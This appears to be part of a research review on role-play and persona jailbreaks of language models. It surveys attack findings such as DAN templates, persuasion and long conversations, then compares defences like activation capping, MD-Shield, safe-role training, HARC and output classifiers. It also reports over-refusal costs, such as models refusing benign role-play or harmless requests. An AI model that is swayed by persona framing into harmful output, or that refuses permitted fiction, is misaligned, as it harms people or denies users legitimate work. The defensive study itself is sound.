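| Written reasoning does not reliably prevent the effect | Qwen3-14B complied with most harmful requests in both modes | Harmful content | Fairly high |
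| Newer releases can be more susceptible | Franco found more successful persuasion against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5 | Harmful content | Moderate for persuasion, low for role-play |
| Fixed DAN-style templates rarely work on recent models | At most 1.0 percent success on Opus 4.8 and 0.2 percent on Fable 5 | Harmful content | High for these two models |
| A role works better in the system message | One prompt on GPT-4 in 2023 | On-topic answers to harmful requests | Low for current models |
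| Long conversations increase the effect | One conversation with GPT-4.1 | Harmful content | Very low |
| Story framing adds little to attacks on agents | ReNeLLM's low success rates in the tests by Mao and colleagues | Harmful actions | Very low |

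## Defences that still allow role-play

A defence against role-play jailbreaks should let a model speak as a villain without acting on the villain's values. The model could write a poisoner's gloating monologue but leave out any usable recipe. If it also had a real decision to make, such as which customer to serve, it would choose as the assistant would. A developer could also prevent many of these jailbreaks by training the model to refuse every villain, but novelists and game designers would lose a useful tool.

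To do this, a model has to tell the story apart from the real world. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models keep to the roles that developers specify, includes a game character that shows the difficulty, a lich-king (an undead ruler). Under one rule, the model must treat whatever the player says as part of the game world. Under another, it must calm the scene immediately if the player uses a safeword, asks to stop, claims to be under 18 or shows real distress. A request for a real poison recipe inside a story comes with no signal as clear as a safeword.

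A jailbreak benchmark alone cannot show whether a defence blocks jailbreaks while still allowing role-play, because a model that broke character at every threat would get a perfect score. Researchers also need to test the model on harmless scenes with villains in them.

### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest defence is a written rule. Singh put a safety directive in the system message, just before the attack. Under this directive, the model had to prevent harm, act honestly, treat everyone fairly, reject unethical personas and put the directive above all other instructions. Even if this had worked, it would not have solved the problem of blocking attacks while allowing role-play, because a model that fully obeyed the directive would not play villains.

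The table shows the agentic ethical score under the Varys prompt, without the directive and then with it. Lower scores are more ethical.

| Training on the game | Gemma-2-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 → 0.252 | 0.246 → 0.270 | 0.155 → 0.173 |
| Payoffs only | 0.275 → 0.251 | 0.279 → 0.240 | 0.155 → 0.160 |
| Reward for moral actions | 0.131 → 0.130 | 0.264 → 0.285 | 0.130 → 0.150 |
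| Reward for moral reasoning | 0.125 → 0.107 | 0.288 → 0.277 | 0.151 → 0.160 |

The results show no reliable effect from the directive in either direction. It lowered the largest model's scores by 1 to 14 percent but raised scores in six of the eight tests on the smaller models. Singh suggests that the directive and the persona conflict, which destabilises the smaller models. However, no score changed by more than 0.039, which is about the standard error of an average over 30 scenarios.

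The directive may have backfired against the override. The untrained Gemma-2-27B's score rose from 0.201 to 0.270, and the score of the version trained only on payoffs rose from 0.177 to 0.261. These changes are larger, but Singh did not test whether they could be due to chance.

The directive may have been less effective because it was in the same system message as the attack. A model that ranks instructions by their source would have ranked the two equally, leaving only the directive's statement that it took precedence as grounds for following it over the attack.

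Qin and colleagues tried an instruction that lets the model play villains but asks it to notice when it is about to justify harm, reject the justification and give a safe answer in character. This lowered the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 44.3 to 35.5 percent. They also tested SafePath, an existing method that begins the model's written reasoning with a short safety reminder, but the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B rose from 25.8 to 33.0 percent.

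### Limiting movement away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues built a defence from the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. They call it activation capping, although it works as a floor. As the model runs, the software checks how far each activation lies towards the assistant's end of the axis, and moves it back if it has gone too far the other way. For an activation h, an axis v scaled to length 1 and a floor τ, the rule is:

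h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position on the axis. If the floor is 5, an activation at position 7 is 2 above it, and the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. An activation at position 3 is 2 below the floor, so the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, and subtracting −2v moves the activation up to 5. Ordinary steering would push both activations by the same amount.

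The researchers capped eight adjacent layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B, because capping a single layer did too little. With the best settings, harmful responses to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 percent. The jailbreaks had originally succeeded at least 65 percent of the time, so more than a quarter would still work. Overall scores did not fall on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the researchers chose the settings by comparing results on these same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the caps could work less well on new jailbreaks.

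None of the four benchmarks tests how well a model plays a character, and capping could make the model much worse at it. The axis measures how far a character is from the assistant, not how evil it is, so a floor that restrains the demon should restrain the equally distant angel about as much. Lu and colleagues also say their floor is close to the default assistant's average position, which suggests it would restrain many harmless characters.

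In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) independently tested the axis, though not capping. They translated a jailbreak that casts the model as a harmful character and tried it on Qwen3-32B in nine languages. Steering the model strongly towards the assistant reduced the rate of clear, useful help with harmful requests from 51.1 to 22.9 percent. This supports the claim that the axis influences whether persona jailbreaks succeed.

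Their other results suggest that a floor set in English would work badly in other languages. They calculated a separate axis for each of 31 languages, and its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, the model's default state was already below the English floor. Capping would therefore alter ordinary answers, especially in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues used unchecked machine translations, which may account for some of the differences.

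### Training a model to reject its own excuses

Qin and colleagues designed MD-Shield to correct the failure they had found, in which a model writes in its reasoning that a request is harmful but complies anyway to stay in character. They took cases where Qwen3-8B had complied, then used GPT-4 to rewrite them as examples of good behaviour. In the rewritten reasoning, the character feels an urge to comply, checks whether the request could cause real harm, and rejects loyalty to the role as a reason to help.

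The model then refuses for a reason that suits the character. A thief might refuse out of professional pride, and a villain out of contempt for petty crime. The answer must not mention safety policies or being an AI. The model still fulfils requests that are harmful only within the fiction, such as one for a magic spell. For milder harms, the character offers an alternative. For example, the fictional assassin Celaena Sardothien responds to a request for a defamatory letter by suggesting a lawful confrontation based on evidence.

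The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 180 of these examples, along with some harmless role-play. They compared it with STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1, two models other teams had trained to reason about safety. The table gives attack success rates, with role fidelity in brackets where they measured it. Role fidelity runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of three yes-or-no judgements: whether the response sounds like the character, fits the character's values and stays in character.

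| Test | Qwen3-8B | MD-Shield | STAR-1 | RealSafe-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases, familiar characters | 25.8% (0.95) | 8.6% (0.98) | 10.9% (0.96) | 5.0% (0.93) |
| Unseen characters | 7.8% (0.97) | 4.4% (0.94) | 3.3% (0.96) | 3.3% (0.94) |
| Role-play requests from SORRY-Bench | 6.6% (0.92) | 2.3% (0.91) | 2.7% (0.43) | 5.2% (0.70) |
| Persuasive prompts | 40.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks collected online | 14.2% | 4.8% | 9.8% | 1.6% |

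The best evidence for MD-Shield comes from SORRY-Bench, an outside benchmark. STAR-1 was almost as safe as MD-Shield there, but its fidelity fell to 0.43 because it often gave generic refusals, while MD-Shield's stayed at 0.91.

It had no such advantage with unseen characters, where STAR-1 was slightly safer and slightly more faithful. That test used 16 characters with five tasks each, or about 80 cases, so the fall from 7.8 to 4.4 percent means about three fewer successful attacks. Both held-out role-play tests also seem easier than the original villain scenes, in which the same Qwen model complied 73.5 percent of the time. Qin and colleagues' own benchmark drew its tasks from the same collection as the persuasive prompts, which they count as an outside test.

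The fidelity scores come from harmful requests, so they measure how the model refuses but not whether it will still write a harmless scene for a villain. The training could also lead the model to give every villain a moral reason to refuse harmful requests. A murderer who always has one may stay in character in each answer but become less believable over a whole novel.

### Training in a safe character

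Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, tried to make the default persona harder to displace. They had Qwen3-Max invent a kind, honest and capable fictional person, then answer hundreds of questions from personality tests and a survey of social values as that person. These questions reveal more about a character than factual ones do, because characters differ more in how they answer them. Qwen3-Max then turned the questions into everyday situations. For instance, a statement about making friends easily became a question about attending a gathering in a new neighbourhood.

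The researchers trained six models with two to eight billion parameters each on these answers and 240 refusals of harmful requests. The training text did not describe the character, so the models had to learn it from the answers. For comparison, they trained other copies on ordinary conversations and refusals of the same harmful requests.

The results depended on how much safety training a model already had. DAN-style prompts succeeded against the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B 66.6 percent of the time, which fell to 30.1 percent with ordinary refusal training and 13.7 percent with the safe role. Against Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already received safety training, they succeeded 7.2 percent of the time. Ordinary refusal training reduced this to 1.3 percent, but the safe role left it at 7.2 percent. Commercial models also have extensive safety training, so the Qwen result is probably more relevant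 to them.

When an attacker forced the answer to begin with an agreeable phrase, safe-role training protected most models better than ordinary refusal training. On Llama, attacks succeeded an average of 42.6 percent of the time after ordinary refusal training and 16.5 percent after safe-role training. This suggests that the safe role affects more than the first few words of an answer. But on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the attack success rate rose from 22.5 percent before any extra training to 28.6 percent with the safe role.

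Pang and colleagues also tried putting the character's description in one model's system message, without any training. The average attack success rate fell from 37.2 to 33.0 percent, compared with 18.8 percent when they trained the model to play the role.

Models given safe-role training scored about the same on nine general benchmarks as models given ordinary refusal training. They were also less likely to refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, though they still didn't fully answer many of them. Llama fully answered 54.0 percent, compared with 30.0 percent after ordinary refusal training. Pang and colleagues say the models answered most such requests before either kind of training, so the extra safety still greatly reduced how many they answered.

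The experiments did not test harmless role-play, so the results fit two possibilities. A model with a more stable safe identity may find it harder to play anyone else, or it may play a villain as a decent actor would.

### Connecting harm to refusal

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the gap between recognising harm and refusing. The researchers found that successful DAN prompts suppressed refusal in Llama-3.1-8B but left the harmfulness direction active. Both signals were strong again over the first 32 tokens of the answer, but by then the model had begun to comply.

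HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, trains the model to activate both directions together when a request is harmful. The training penalty for a harmful request is:

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm measures how closely the model's activations at the end of the request match the harmfulness direction, and p_ref measures how closely those just before the answer match the refusal direction. For harmful requests, both should reach the margin m. If m were 0.5, a disguised request with p_harm at 0.6 and p_ref at 0.1 would incur a penalty of 0.4 because p_ref is 0.4 below the margin. For harmless requests, the penalty applies when either measure rises above zero.

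Chua and colleagues apply a similar penalty to the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case an attack hides the harm until the model starts writing. They also train the model on explicit refusals and penalise changes to its behaviour on harmless prompts. The formula adds two separate penalties and does not make refusal depend directly on harmfulness. The link between refusal and harmfulness has to develop through training both on the same requests.

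The average success rate across four kinds of jailbreak fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B. After training, DAN prompts activated both directions in Llama, much as plain harmful requests do. This suggests the method addresses the weakness that persona prompts exploit, although the average also includes other attacks.

Chua and colleagues report that the models refused fewer harmless requests than before and kept their general abilities. This would be a clear improvement on the steering that Chowdhury and colleagues tested, which restored refusal but made Gemma refuse most benign role-play requests. However, general tests of over-refusal do not show whether the models would refuse harmless fiction. A murderer's threat in a harmless scene might activate the harmfulness direction as the model writes it, and HARC would then make a refusal more likely.

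In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues similarly found that a model's decision to answer and its judgement that a request is safe lie along nearly unrelated directions. Weakening the tendency to answer therefore reduces jailbreaks but makes the model refuse more harmless requests, and strengthening it does the reverse. Their method instead changes the model's weights to align the two directions, so that the decision to answer depends on the judgement of safety.

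### Judging the output

A classifier can check the finished answer regardless of who is supposed to be speaking. It can block working instructions for a weapon whether they come from the assistant, a character such as Varys or an unnamed chemist, and otherwise let the model play any role.

Checking only the prompt is less suitable. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a study of jailbreak detection, groups requests to play a criminal or a malicious expert with harmful requests placed inside a low-risk story. Many crime writers make similar requests, so a detector that relied on the role would block harmless fiction.

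The AI judges that score jailbreak experiments do much the same job as an output classifier, so their accuracy gives a rough idea of how accurate a classifier could be. Lu and colleagues compared their judge with a human on 200 responses to persona jailbreaks, and the two agreed 91.6 percent of the time. The MLCommons judge made far more errors when its developers checked it against human labels. Neither result shows how well a classifier would perform against attackers trying to fool both it and the model.

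False alarms matter more when most role-play is harmless. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 villain scenes contain harmful instructions. A classifier that caught all 10 but wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest would block about 50 harmless scenes, so about five in six of its alarms would be false.

A guard can also read the model's activations instead of its text. Researchers found that many jailbroken requests still register internally as harmful, and they used that signal to build a detector. They report that it performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated safety classifier, across different jailbreaks. Persuasive rewording could weaken such a detector, since it often made harmful requests register as harmless.

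Output classifiers offer much less protection against bad moral choices. When Gemma played Varys and served the wealthy customer instead of the family with the sick child, its answer contained no dangerous information. Serving a customer is normally harmless, and the choice looks bad only to someone who knows about the family. A classifier would need to see the situation and the alternatives and judge which action was right. Singh could score these choices because people had rated every option in advance, but a deployed agent has no such ratings.

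For moral choices, a developer could instead keep the character out of the decision. The model would choose the action in one call, without any persona, and describe it in the character's voice in a second. This would work only if the developer controlled what reached the first call, because a persona hidden in a retrieved document could influence the choice.

### The defences compared

An asterisk marks defences whose results come only from the people who designed or proposed them. The table leaves out steering at layer 21 and moral-reward training, both of which clearly improved Gemma-2-27B's choices under the Varys prompt in Singh's experiments. The training did not clearly improve the smaller models' choices under that prompt, and Singh did not test the steering on them.

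| Defence | Outcome tested | Models | Attacks unseen in training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety directive* | Moral choices | Gemma-2-9B and 27B, Llama-3.1-8B | Not applicable, since the directive involves no training | Tells the model to reject unethical personas |
| Activation capping* | Harmful content | Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Not applicable, but the researchers chose settings on the test jailbreaks | No overall loss on four benchmarks; effect on harmless role-play unmeasured |
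| MD-Shield* | Harmful content | Qwen3-8B | Lower success with unseen characters and on outside benchmarks | Role fidelity of 0.91 to 0.98, measured on harmful requests |
| Safe-role training* | Harmful content | Six models of 2 to 8 billion parameters | Large gains on most pretrained models, few on models with existing safety training | Full answers to only 36 to 66 percent of harmless requests that sound dangerous |
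| HARC* | Harmful content | Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, at two sizes each | About 79 percent lower success across four jailbreak methods on the smaller models; the average does not isolate unseen attacks | Fewer refusals of harmless requests, according to its developers |
| Output classifiers | Harmful content | Any model whose output the classifier can read | Depends on the classifier | False alarms on harmless fiction |
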